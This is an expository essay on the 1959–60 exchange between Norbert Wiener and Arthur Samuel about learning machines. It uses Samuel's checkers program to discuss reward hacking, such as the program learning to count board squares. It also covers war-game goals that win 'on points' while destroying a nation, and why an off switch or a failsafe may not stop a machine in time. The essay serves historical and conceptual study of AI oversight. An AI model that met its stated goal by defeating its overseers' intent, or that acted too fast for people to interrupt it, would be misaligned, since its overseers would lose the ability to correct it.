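# Learning machines that reach their goals in unintended ways, and the problem of stopping them partway

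## Goals, strategies and stopping: the background

A learning machine changes how it chooses actions based on its past results. Its builders give it a measure of success and some rules, and it learns the rest from experience. It may then reach its goal in a way they would have rejected, and by the time they understand what it is doing, it may be too late or too costly to stop it. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned of such machines in a 1959 lecture. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied in *Science* in 1960. Both had in mind a program Samuel had written that learned to play checkers (draughts in Britain).

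In checkers, a player with two kings against one can win from practically any arrangement of the pieces. Suppose a program has stored all these arrangements, each with a winning score, and its only instruction is to win. It tries every legal move and finds that each leads to a position marked as won, so it has no reason to prefer finishing the game to shuffling a king back and forth. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes this problem, which caused several early attempts at learning to fail. Samuel's solution was to reduce the size of each score slightly for every move needed to reach the position. The program then prefers a near win to a distant one and, when losing, plays for delay.

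The *stated goal* is the measure of success given to a system, here a winning position. The *rules* determine which moves are legal, and they allow aimless moves. A *strategy* (machine-learning researchers say "policy") is the way of choosing actions that a system arrives at in pursuit of its stated goal. The *intent* is what the people who set the goal wanted, including the conditions they did not write down. In the endgame, the unwritten condition was that the program should finish the game without delay.

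*Interruption* means stopping a system, or overriding its actions, before it has finished what it is doing. *Correction* means changing its goal or strategy, during or between runs, without ending its use. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, also names the two separately, as "human interference" and "a change in policy". Samuel interrupted practice games that reached 70 moves, and if the learning went astray, he could correct the program by returning it by hand to an earlier condition and letting it continue from there.

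An interruption leaves the work and the world in a *half-finished state*. In checkers this is a board with some pieces on it, which harms nobody. Even so, the 70-move limit affected what the program learned. When play stopped, a separate part of the program judged which side was ahead, and its judgment counted as a result, so a lead at move 70 was worth as much as a win. Later researchers used the term *safe interruptibility* to mean that a learner does not learn from interruptions to avoid or seek them. *Corrigibility* is the broader property of a system that lets the people responsible for it stop or change it.

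### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel worked on the program in his spare time. He had a version playing on the IBM 701 in 1952 and one that learned in 1955, which he demonstrated on television on 24 February 1956. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) traces the growing use of the phrase "machine learning" by 1953 among researchers in pattern recognition, who often justified learning programs by their capacity for originality. Samuel had a more practical aim. Programmers had to specify every method of solution in minute detail, and he hoped a machine that learned from experience would save them much of that work. He set aside the idea of training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, because the networks anyone could then build were tiny compared with an animal's nervous system. Instead, he designed a structure that could learn certain things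 about one game.

Checkers suited Samuel because it has a definite goal and known rules, and because nobody then knew a procedure that guaranteed a win or a draw. A program could not search the whole game, which he estimated would involve about 10^40 choices and take 10^21 centuries at three billion choices a second.

The program therefore looked ahead a few moves and estimated the rest. It generated each legal move from the current board, then each legal reply, and so on, for at least three moves counting both sides. It looked further where captures were pending, but never beyond twenty moves. It scored each board at the end of these lines and worked backwards using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that at every turn the machine will pick the highest score available and the opponent the lowest. Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +20 and −7, and another allows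 replies that lead to +4 and +3. The program plays the second move, because the worst that can follow is +3 rather than −7.

The scores came from an *evaluation function*, a formula that gives a position a number so that options can be compared. Samuel's was for the most part a weighted sum of features:

$$S = P + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_{16} f_{16}$$

Here $P$ is the advantage in pieces, with a king and an ordinary man valued in the ratio three to two. Each $f$ measures how the two sides compare on some feature of the board, and each $w$ is that feature's weight. In the definitions in Samuel's appendix, mobility counts the squares to which a side could move, one measure of centre control counts the men on eight central squares, and a "dyke" is a string of three pieces on adjacent diagonal squares. If mobility has weight 4 and centre control weight 2, then three extra squares of mobility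 and one man fewer in the centre add 4 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 10 to the score. Some features paired two simpler ones, so that a combination could affect the score in a way its parts did not.

Samuel tried two kinds of learning on this base. The simpler was rote learning, in which the program saved each position it met with the score from its look-ahead. When a later three-move search ended at a saved position, the saved score already included three moves of analysis, so the search was in effect six moves deep. The program then saved the new score too. To save space, it discarded positions it seldom used. With some 53,000 positions on tape, it played a very good opening and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that the middle game would need at least twenty times as many positions.

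### How the weights changed

In the other kind of learning, which Samuel called generalization, the program adjusted its weights instead of storing positions. He set two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, against each other. Alpha revised its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same ones for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights (in later tests Alpha first had to win a majority of games). If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these the program reduced Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude change meant to get it out of a dead end.

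To revise weights after single moves, Samuel needed a way to judge scores before the game ended, and he used look-ahead. At each turn, Alpha took the score that look-ahead gave the current board and subtracted the score it had saved for the board at its previous turn. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the earlier score had been too low and that the features that had counted in Alpha's favour deserved more weight. A negative delta suggested the reverse. For each feature, the program kept a running correlation $C$, between −1 and +1, which recorded how often the sign of the feature's contribution had matched the sign of delta.

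Some invented numbers show one adjustment under the rule of the first tests. Mobility stands at $C = 0.36$ and centre control at $C = 0.20$. Delta comes out positive. In the earlier score mobility had contributed positively and centre control negatively, so mobility matched and centre control did not. Early in training each result moves the correlation one sixteenth of the way towards +1 or −1:

- Mobility: 0.36 + (1 − 0.36)/16 = 0.40
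- Centre control: 0.20 − (1 + 0.20)/16 = 0.125

The program then turned correlations into weights. The feature with the highest correlation got a fixed maximum weight, say 8. For any other feature, the program divided the highest correlation by that feature's own, rounded down to a whole number $n$, and divided the maximum weight by $2^n$. Before the move, the ratio for centre control was 0.36/0.20 = 1.8, so $n$ was 1 and the weight was 4. After the move, the ratio was 0.40/0.125 = 3.2, so $n$ was 3 and the weight was 1. An extra man in the centre had counted half as much as an extra square of mobility, and after one move it counted an eighth as much.

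As experience accumulated, the divisor doubled repeatedly from 16 to 256 and then stayed there. If it had grown in step with the number of results, all results would have counted equally. Samuel kept it lower so that recent results could outweigh earlier ones. The program also counted how often each active feature had the lowest correlation, and eventually replaced a feature that repeatedly ranked last with one from a reserve list.

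Samuel pointed out a flaw in this scheme in a footnote. The procedure favours scores that agree with later scores, and a quantity that never changes always does. The program could therefore end up counting the squares on the checkerboard, which would give perfectly consistent scores that are useless for choosing moves. Researchers now use the term *reward hacking*, or specification gaming, for scoring well on the stated goal in a way that defeats the intent. Samuel prevented it by forcing the program to include the piece advantage in the sum and not letting the learning procedure alter it.

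### What Samuel fixed and what he left open

The piece advantage also steered the learning toward winning. If the programmer reversed its sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and would get better at it with practice. Samuel counted the sign among the instructions that define the task. He also wrote the rules, the search, the procedure for changing weights and the full list of 38 features from which the program drew its 16. He wanted the program to generate its own features but knew no satisfactory way to do it. He could not supply every concept that experts use, because he had tried and failed to define some of them.

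He did not choose which 16 features were in use at a given time, their weights, or even whether each should count for or against a side. In the first series of 28 games at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. In a second, steadier series the program found after 13 or 14 games that many of the initial signs were wrong. Samuel's table of weights after 42 games has a combination of mobility and centre control in first place, with a weight of 2^18, and the kings' control of the centre in second, with 2^16. (The spread in the table is much steeper than the rule in his text would give.)

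Nobody designed the play that these weights produced, either. The program played extremely poorly at first, but by the end of the first series observers were calling it a better-than-average player. Samuel reports that it never learned to play conventionally, with weak openings and a good middle game. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king sat in a double corner, one of the two safest places on the board.

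Wiener described the learning somewhat differently. In his account, the machine pauses from time to time, reviews past games, and works out which weights best separate the wins from the losses. Samuel's program changed its weights during play by comparing its own scores, and used the results of games only to decide whether Beta should copy Alpha and whether Alpha needed a jolt. Winning therefore influenced the weights less directly than Wiener's readers would have supposed. In both accounts, the programmer supplies the features and the machine finds the weights.

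Samuel and Wiener also differ on how long the machine took to outplay its programmer. Samuel gave 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. Wiener wrote of 10 to 20 hours, and he kept that range in the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948), where he cites Samuel's paper. Neither man explains the difference. A game lasted some 34 minutes, given Samuel's usual limit of about 30 seconds a move and an average of 68 moves. Ten hours would cover about 18 games, and the whole first series would take about 16 hours, so Wiener may have had the full series in mind, though his text doesn't link the figure to it.

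Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) reported that the program consistently beat Samuel, but that was a modest standard. Its famous 1962 win over Robert Nealey, a Connecticut player, owed much to a blunder by Nealey, according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. In 1966 it lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship. Samuel conceded in his 1967 sequel, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that it still could not outplay masters.

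### The texts of the dispute

Samuel's paper appeared in July 1959, a few months before Wiener spoke. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, was still commenting on Wiener two decades later, but the main texts fall within about five years:

- **27 December 1959:** Wiener lectures in Chicago, at the meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.
- **6 May 1960:** *Science* prints an article adapted from the lecture, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*.
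- **16 September 1960:** *Science* prints Samuel's reply, on the date given in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*.
- **1961:** Wiener brings out the second edition of *Cybernetics*, with a new chapter that takes in learning machines.
- **1964:** Wiener publishes *God and Golem, Inc.*, on points where cybernetics touches religion. The Chessprogramming wiki notes that it refers to Samuel's checkers program.

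## Wiener's case: machines can win in ways we did not want, and we may not know when to stop them

Wiener had written down both parts of his warning ten years before he wrote about Samuel's program. In 1949 *The New York Times* asked him what the coming age of machines would be like, and he sent an article that never ran. *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013) reports that the Sunday editor wanted a rewrite, and that the paper then asked for the first draft again to combine the two drafts. Wiener, who was travelling in Mexico, let the matter drop. A scholar came across the article in the MIT archives in 2012.

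In the article, Wiener warned that machines would do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". He illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A father wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon a man from the factory where his son works comes to tell him that the son has died in the machinery and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. The father then wishes his son back, but a ghost comes, and he uses his last wish to send it away. Wiener also warned about machines that learn. He wrote that every degree of independence people gave them was "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", and he compared them to a genie that will not willingly go back into its bottle.

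In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener used the two tales to describe two types of machine. A machine that cannot learn is literal-minded, like the monkey's paw, and people should examine the laws of its action before they let it decide anything. A machine that learns is like the genie, because it is not obliged to decide as its owners would have. By 1961 he had given up this division, and in a chapter he added to *Cybernetics* he called learning machines literal-minded too. A learning machine takes its stated goal literally and finds its own strategy, so it combines the faults of the paw and the genie, and Wiener's mature argument depends on that combination.

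Wiener also grew more worried about the machines themselves. In the 1950 book he thought that machines were far too crude to take control of anyone, and that the real risk was people using them to control other people. He advised readers not to take too seriously the novelist Samuel Butler, who had imagined machines conquering mankind. In 1960 Wiener wrote that Butler's catastrophe was coming "nearer and nearer". By then Arthur Samuel's program had learned to beat its programmer, and Wiener made it his main evidence.

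### The argument in steps

Wiener opened his 1960 article by attacking the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people inferred from this belief that a machine must always remain under human control, and Wiener rejected that too. Across his texts from 1960 to 1964, he made the following argument, though he never numbered its steps.

1. A learning machine can arrive at strategies that its designer did not foresee. (Wiener argues this from Samuel's program.)
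2. Each level of learning in a machine takes away some of the designer's understanding of how it reaches its results. (An argument from the way such programs work.)
3. The machine pursues its stated goal exactly as people have defined it, and gives no weight to anything they left out. (An argument, which he illustrates with tales of magic.)
4. People often leave out things that matter to them. (Mostly analogy, with some argument in the case of war.)
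5. Therefore a machine can achieve its stated goal by a strategy that defeats the intent, and its designer may not see this coming.
6. People avert harm by watching what happens and adjusting, so they can stop a machine in time only if they learn in time that danger is near. (An argument, with an analogy from medicine.)
7. The machine may work faster than they do, and they may have lost track of its intermediate steps, so they may learn too late. (An argument.)
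8. Therefore the power to turn a machine off does not by itself make it safe.
9. Therefore, if nobody can usefully interfere once the machine has started, the purpose must be right before it starts.

The last step of Wiener's argument is a conditional, which readers who know only its most famous phrase tend to miss. He claimed that if people use a machine too fast and irrevocable to interfere with, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He did not claim that people must always specify their purposes perfectly.

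### Originality and lost understanding

Wiener meant something fairly modest by originality. He granted that the factors a checkers program can consider may be rigid, but he found originality in its tactics, which its programmer might not foresee, and in how it weighted those factors in detail. He therefore held that such machines escape "the completely effective control" of their makers. The program still made only legal moves and played to win. It had escaped control in the sense that its maker could no longer anticipate or outplay it.

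In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener considered the objection that the designer built all this in. He accepted it in one sense, since Samuel did write the program. But if Samuel had foreseen every new habit the program would form, he should have had no trouble beating it, and for a period he lost to it rather consistently.

This is a proper argument, though it proves less than Wiener wanted. A desk calculator multiplies faster than the engineer who designed it, and he knows exactly what procedure it follows. Losing to a machine may show only that it calculates more. Wiener also conceded that Samuel was no expert and could win again after some further practice. The weights are better evidence, since some of them contradicted Samuel's own initial guesses. (Samuel denied that this amounted to originality, for reasons he gave in his reply.)

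The second step concerns what Wiener called the "programming of programming". He distinguished several levels of decision in chess. A player chooses a move based on a strategy for the game, and chooses the strategy by comparing strategies over many past games. The player must also judge how much of the past is still relevant, since old games lose their value as theory advances. Each level draws on a longer record than the one below it. A machine with fixed weights works only at the lowest level. An opponent soon finds it rigid, and a trick that beats it once will beat it every time. A learning machine also works at the next level up, where it revises its weights, so old tricks begin to fail.

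Wiener mostly states the effect on the designer without deriving it, but the reasoning is easy to supply. A designer who writes the weights can explain why the machine preferred one move to another. If he writes only a procedure for finding weights, he has to look up the values it found, and he also needs the games to explain why it found them. If a further procedure decides which games should count, he is another step removed from the machine's choice of move. Wiener says that this kind of programming removes from the designer's and operator's minds an "effective understanding" of many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

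With the word "effective", Wiener conceded that people may, in principle, be able to understand every machine they make sooner or later. But he denied that they would do so in less time than the machine takes to run, or even within any given number of years. Samuel's program is a rather weak example, because Samuel could print its sixteen weights and read them. This step in the argument becomes more convincing as machines learn at more levels. Wiener knew of no specific limit to how many levels they might reach, though he expected that the human brain would be better at some level for a long time.

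In 1961 Wiener added an analogy from nature. A cobra strikes each time as if for the first time. A mongoose provokes it with feints, which come earlier and earlier in relation to the strikes, until the mongoose bites while the snake is extended and cannot recover. Wiener had watched such a fight, though he did not guarantee his interpretation of it. He saw no reason to think the mongoose was faster; it wins because its movements take account of more of the fight so far. The example separates the advantage of learning from the advantage of speed, which most of his other examples mix.

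### Winning as defined

A learning machine needs a goal that leaves no doubt about what counts as success. Wiener compared learning without one to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen keeps changing the rules. Nobody can learn to win that game, because winning has no meaning in it. Checkers has a perfect criterion for success, but most human purposes don't, so people have to invent one before the machine can learn. The machine doesn't learn whatever they leave out of that criterion.

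War worried Wiener most. He thought it likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because the number it would need would probably wipe out humanity first, and the weapons would change too fast for the lessons to hold. It would have to learn from a war game, which needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, Wiener argued, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but destroys the nation.

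Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the game awards ten points for each enemy base destroyed. One plan destroys twelve bases and loses all ten cities at home, for 120 points. A more careful plan destroys eight bases and saves the cities, for 80. The machine chooses the first plan. If the designers remember to deduct five points for each city lost, the first plan drops to 70 and the machine chooses the second. But they also have to remember to deduct points for famine, disease and every other harm they want to avoid. Wiener pointed out that people knew these effects of atomic war only by conjecture, so even designers who thought of them would have to guess how many points to deduct.

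Wiener also had reasons to expect omissions in this case. War games had always lagged behind the facts of war, and there were no experts in atomic war because nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. The people who set the rules also had interests. If nuclear war was self-destructive, armies lost much of their purpose and missile companies lost an ideal market, so many would prefer to forget the consequences. These arguments about institutions support the fourth step better than any of the folk tales do.

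*God and Golem, Inc.* also argues more generally that a partial view of human purposes did little harm in the past because people lacked the means to carry it very far, and that better engineering removes this protection. By this reasoning, a flaw in a stated goal can stay harmless for years and become dangerous when the machine improves, even if nobody has changed the goal.

Only part of the monkey's paw analogy applies to machines. The father's request omits a condition so obvious that he never thinks to state it, and the paw grants the request as worded. A program that plays to win treats unstated conditions in the same way. But in the story, a holy man has enchanted the paw to teach people the folly of defying fate, so every wish is bound to end badly. A machine has no such enchantment, so it may harm what people left out of the goal or may happen to leave it alone. The story shows how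 a request can differ from what the person wants, but not how often that happens.

Wiener could have used real cases from Samuel's 1959 paper, which he cited elsewhere. That paper described the aimless king moves in the endgame and warned about counting squares. The *Science* article mentions neither. It does discuss the clumsy endgame, but Wiener blamed that on using one strategy for every stage of play. His central claim about machines that follow instructions literally therefore rested on hypothetical examples, and the evidence from actual systems came much later.

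Wiener's 1950 book describes a possible safeguard, which is to build rules into a machine as constraints rather than preferences. A preference makes some behaviour more likely, while a constraint fixes it unalterably. He wrote that a chess machine that learns may, without notice, start doing something else entirely if the rules of chess are not built in as constraints. Constraints limit what a learning machine can become, but designers can only fix what they have thought of, and the disastrous war plan obeys every rule of the war game.

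### Why an off switch is not enough

In 1961, Wiener questioned whether people could turn off a learning machine effectively. To do so, they must know whether the danger point has come, and having built the machine does not guarantee that they will know. He was answering an objection he often heard to these warnings, that learning machines could pose no new danger because anyone could turn them off.

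Wiener's reasoning rests on feedback, the central idea of his cybernetics. A person steers by comparing what is happening with what should be happening, then correcting the difference. Wiener's medical example was locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient can no longer sense the position of his body. He cannot stand because he does not know when he is falling, though he could correct the fall if he did. Wiener considered this as great a deprivation as paralysis. An operator who has a working switch but does not know what the machine is about to do is in the patient's position.

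Ataxia is a close analogy because, in Wiener's view, the same theory of feedback covers nerves and machines. He had made a similar comparison in 1948, in a magazine article adapted from *Cybernetics*. There he also described purpose tremor, in which the muscles overshoot their mark and swing back and forth uncontrollably. His 1960 argument used only the missing signal of ataxia. The tremor suggests that an operator who has information may still correct too violently, a problem Wiener did not pursue.

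Wiener's plainest example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold stock may have bankrupted him. If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and can sell only 7,000, it will have 540,000 unsold bottles after 180 days. The owner could have switched it off on any of those days, but he didn't know he needed to. The example also shows how a machine can reach its goal in a way we did not want, since "maximum productivity" is a poor statement of what the owner wanted.

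Wiener's condition for a useful interruption can be written as an inequality, although he did not write one himself:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The three terms on the left are the times people need to notice a sign of trouble, work out what it means, and act. The right-hand side is the time from the first sign until the harm is beyond repair. A fast machine shortens the right-hand side, as in Wiener's example of a car that hits the wall before the driver can react to what he sees. In the bottle factory, the right-hand side is months long, but the owner takes even longer to notice the trouble. Lost understanding lengthens the time people need to work out what a sign means. Slowing a machine down would not help an owner who never looks at his sales figures, though Wiener tended to attribute all of these problems to speed.

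Wiener saw that the mismatch in speed does not depend on which party is more intelligent. A machine can work faster than people at a task without being more intelligent than they are, and the same difficulty arises whenever two controllers with very different time scales work together, whichever is slower. He ended the 1960 article with a case in which the human is faster. Science develops so slowly that fifty years of it are like a day in a person's life. A scientist who believes that science serves human ends needs to keep checking that belief, but can do so only in part because he sees so little of the process.

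Wiener gave two reasons in 1961 for thinking that people may lack the information. The first was that digital machines are so fast that people have little time to notice signs of danger and think them through. The second, that the checkers program could beat its programmer, Samuel, is weaker because a losing player may still see that he is losing. Samuel could count the pieces, and people can often recognise a bad result that they could not have prevented. Wiener made a better argument in 1960, when he located the danger in consequences "outside the frame of the strategy of the game". A general can follow the score of a war game and learn nothing about his cities if the score leaves them out. Whether people can tell in time is an empirical question, and experiments on it came decades later.

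Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" illustrates this half of the argument. A boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it. In 1960 Wiener remarked that if the boy had had to look for the right charm in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it. Unlike the factory owner, the boy knows he should stop the broom, but he does not know how. In the 1961 retelling he tries to interrupt it by breaking the broomstick over his knee, and both halves go on carrying water. Wiener drew no lesson from the broken broom. He generally wrote as though stopping a machine in time would end the trouble, and did not ask what state a halted process might leave behind.

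### Handles, failsafes and human critics

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener observed that people usually get what they want by comparing intermediate results with what they expected. They can turn back because "the feedback goes through us". If designers instead build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it reaches its final goal, catastrophe becomes much more likely. The designers must then foresee every step, whereas people who can watch the process need only look ahead a certain distance and think again as new difficulties arise.

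This demand is very severe given the first step of his argument. A learning machine arrives at strategies that its designer did not foresee, so the designer cannot foresee every step. Wiener did not combine the two claims, but together they make a case against letting a learning machine run without inspection wherever a mistake would be serious.

Wiener preferred to have some means of taking over. He wrote that he would hate to ride in an automatic car on its first trial unless it had a handle with which he could take control if he found himself "driving smack into a tree". Such a handle would help the passenger, though not the bottle-factory owner, because the passenger can look out of the window and recognise the danger without knowing anything about the photoelectric controls. If the car is slow enough, he also has time to act.

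Engineers at the time put much faith in failsafe devices, which make a breakdown happen in a harmless way. A pump, for example, should fail by emptying itself of water, because it might otherwise explode. Wiener considered this legitimate against a particular danger that people understand. But an engineer can't choose a harmless way to fail without knowing what the harm would be, so the technique is worth very little against a danger nobody has recognised. Wiener allowed that failsafe devices might be necessary to avoid a human catastrophe but denied that they could be sufficient. This argument uses no analogy and does not depend on a machine's speed or ability to learn.

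Wiener proposed keeping a person in the process as a critic when a machine's success can't be reduced to a formula. His main example was translation, where one machine could turn an English text into Danish and a second could turn it back, to test whether the result was recognisably equivalent to the original. Someone who knows English has to judge that, and Wiener doubted that linguists would soon find formal rules that could replace that judgment. He therefore thought an expert translator should teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher does. The machine could also offer several versions of each sentence for the expert to choose from, so that criticism began before the whole translation was finished. He applied the same reasoning to medical diagnosis, where a machine might pick out elements for the doctor to use. If the machine instead followed a closed, permanent policy,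 he expected it to cause much illness and many deaths sooner or later.

A human critic addresses both parts of the problem. Expert judgment takes the place of the criterion that nobody can write down, and reviewing the work in stages provides the feedback that an unattended run lacks. Review also slows the work, which Wiener accepted because he hoped only that the translator would get through considerably more text than before. It also requires an expert, and Wiener had already said that there were none in atomic war.

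### Slaves, gadget worshippers and the last interview

A handle or a critic is useful only if the machine yields to it. Wiener's remarks on slavery in the 1960 article bear on whether it would. He wrote that slavery, apart from its cruelty, contradicts itself because a master wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help him and subservient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions. Wiener concluded that as machines came to operate at a higher level, they came closer to dominating people.

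This analogy fits awkwardly with the rest of Wiener's case. The Greek had purposes of his own, which gave him a reason to resist. But Wiener's learning machine pursues whatever goal people have set, and the trouble he describes elsewhere comes from how literally it does so. The analogy works better as a point about reliance, because a master who cannot follow his adviser's reasoning ends up accepting his conclusions, whatever the adviser wants. Wiener also wrote "complete" both times, so he ruled out only perfect intelligence together with perfect obedience. He left open how much of each a machine might combine, a question that researchers on corrigibility later studied mathematically.

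In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener also asked why anyone would hand over so much to machines. He described the "gadget worshiper", who admires machines for their speed and accuracy and is impatient with undependable human beings. He suspected another motive, the wish to avoid personal responsibility for a dangerous decision, and compared it to the custom of issuing some blank cartridges to a firing squad. A machine that seems objective and that its user cannot fully understand makes this responsibility easy to avoid.

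Wiener returned to this theme in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview of 24 February 1964, less than a month before he died. He said the danger was essentially intellectual laziness, and that if people let machines become smarter than they were, it would be suicide and not assassination. He thought it would be a long time, if ever, before machines learned more than people. He again warned that the criterion for winning a war had better be what people really want and not "a formalization of what you want", or a computer may win the war technically and destroy everything. He also reused his earlier examples of the over-productive factory, which he now treated as a problem of whole markets, and the checkers program, which had beaten its inventor "until he learned a little more about checkers".

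The stress on laziness is hard to reconcile with the argument about information. A lazy operator can try harder, but even a diligent one may act too late if he receives no sign of danger. Wiener did suggest in the interview how a machine might supply some of what people lacked. While others were asking for systems that would signal when to push the nuclear button, he wanted systems that would work out the consequences of pushing it under many different circumstances and signal when not to.

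## Samuel's case: a machine only carries out its programmer's intentions

Four months after Wiener's article, Samuel published a reply in *Science* titled "A Refutation", defending the popular belief that Wiener had attacked. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes him as saying that "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". He allowed one exception, an occasional malfunction.

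Samuel did not deny that a machine can seem to want something. Today in Science History reproduces his explanation, which puts the machine's "intentions" in inverted commas. Some are the programmer's own, specified in advance, and the rest are "subsidiary intentions", which follow from those by rules the programmer also specified. In checkers, winning was Samuel's own intention. Holding the centre of the board was a subsidiary one, because the program favoured it only after Samuel's rule for changing weights had given it a high weight.

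The belief is older than Samuel. Halpern's *No Ghost in the Machine* begins with Ada Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. The American Scholar has published a version about modern software, in which even the most amazing program comes down to orders for elementary operations on 1s and 0s. Lovelace had no learning programs to consider, but Samuel had written one that changed its own weights, so he had to explain how a machine could do that and still only follow orders.

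### Rules that change rules

One objection to Samuel's view is that a program that rewrites its own rules ends up with rules its programmer didn't write. Samuel answered this in 1964, when he spoke to Burck, who was writing for *Fortune*. He said people would write programs that modify their own rules, and programs that modify how they make those modifications. One machine would program another, or even design and build a more powerful one. But he said no machine would do any of this until somebody had shown it how.

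Samuel used no symbols, but the reasoning is easy to put into them. Let $p_0$ be the program as its author first writes it, $x_t$ what the program meets with at step $t$, and $U$ the rule by which it learns:

$$p_{t+1} = U(p_t, x_t)$$

After a thousand steps the program may share no weights with $p_0$, but $p_0$, $U$ and the experience still completely determine it. If a rule $V$ revises $U$, somebody wrote $V$ or the program of the machine that wrote it, and however long this chain is, it ends with a person. When Samuel's program played against a copy of itself, even the experience came from programs he had written.

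Samuel thought that anyone who still disagreed had to believe in magic, or believe that the human will is an illusion and that people act as mechanically as machines. This is a strong argument against the idea that a machine can acquire a will simply by learning. Anyone who thinks a new purpose has appeared should be able to say at which step it appeared, and every step applies a rule that somebody wrote.

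### Derived, foreseen and wanted

Samuel explains where a machine's behaviour comes from, but it doesn't follow that the programmer foresaw that behaviour or would have approved of it.

A person can write instructions without being able to foresee their results. For example, one arithmetic rule halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, this takes ten steps, but starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Both results follow strictly from two short instructions, but hardly anyone could guess the second without running them. The programmer of a learning machine is in the same position, except that the rule is longer and some of the numbers come from other people.

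Programmers may also disapprove of a result that follows from their intentions. Suppose a haulage firm programs a machine to find the shortest routes, and the shortest route for its heaviest lorries runs past a primary school. The route derives from the firm's intention by the firm's own rules, but the firm never intended to send lorries past the school and may be appalled when it finds out. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" blurs this distinction because it treats whatever the rules produce as an intention.

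Samuel's own 1959 paper, published fourteen months before the reply, contains examples of several combinations of what he foresaw and what he wanted. He did not foresee that the program would reverse many of the signs he had started it with, but he was glad of the improvement. He foresaw that it might learn to count the squares on the board, which he did not want, and he prevented it. He evidently neither foresaw nor wanted the aimless king moves in the endgame, and he had to give the program what he called "a sense of direction" to get rid of them. All three derived from rules he had written, and none involved a will.

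The phrase "put in" is similarly ambiguous. In the abstract of the 1959 paper, Samuel says he gave the program a list of features whose correct signs and relative weights were "unknown and unspecified". If "put in" refers to answers, the belief is false, since the program produced better signs than anyone had put in. If it refers only to the method for finding answers, the belief is true of every program that runs properly, so it doesn't help predict what a particular program will do. On this second reading, a programming error also counts as something people have put in. Samuel's exception for malfunctions presumably covers a faulty circuit, but a working machine will execute a mistaken line of code as written.

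In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener uses theology to address the same gap. He considers the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, in which the Devil plays a kind of game against God for human souls. The Devil is God's creature, and all his power to act seems to come from God. The contest is real only if God's knowledge or power has limits. Wiener then describes the inventor of a game-playing machine as a limited creator. An all-knowing being would find checkers trivial because it would know the best line of play in full, but no human had worked that out. So a machine whose powers all come from its maker can still beat him, and only an all-knowing maker could be sure of the result in advance.

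### A machine with no will

Samuel's reply answers part of Wiener's article. Taken literally, Wiener's comparison of machines to clever slaves and his warning about Butler's catastrophe both assume that machines have purposes of their own. If Samuel is right that learning creates no such purposes, both are much weaker.

In the war game, however, a machine can win on points and destroy the country without wanting anything. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the forum *LessWrong*, describes parts of the article as strikingly close to the forum's discussions of AI risk. The passages it quotes include the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice, in which the enchanted broom also needs no will to do damage.

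Samuel's maxim even supports Wiener here. If nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, then a war machine whose designers left the nation's cities out of the score will give no weight to them. It will carry out a plan that sacrifices the cities, which a machine with a will of its own might conceivably refuse to do.

Where a machine's goals come from also doesn't affect whether people can stop it in time. Samuel told Burck that his program beat him because its perfect memory, great accuracy and enormous speed let it finish in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. He offered this as a reason not to be overawed, since the analysis was "detailed but unimaginative" and used nothing a person could not know. But a supervisor who needs years to repeat the analysis can't check it before the machine moves, which was Wiener's worry.

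Samuel's argument is strongest as an argument about blame. When a machine does harm by following its instructions, it makes no sense to hold the machine responsible, because somebody wrote those instructions. Wiener, who was suspicious of people's reasons for handing decisions to machines, would have agreed.

### The exception for an artificial brain

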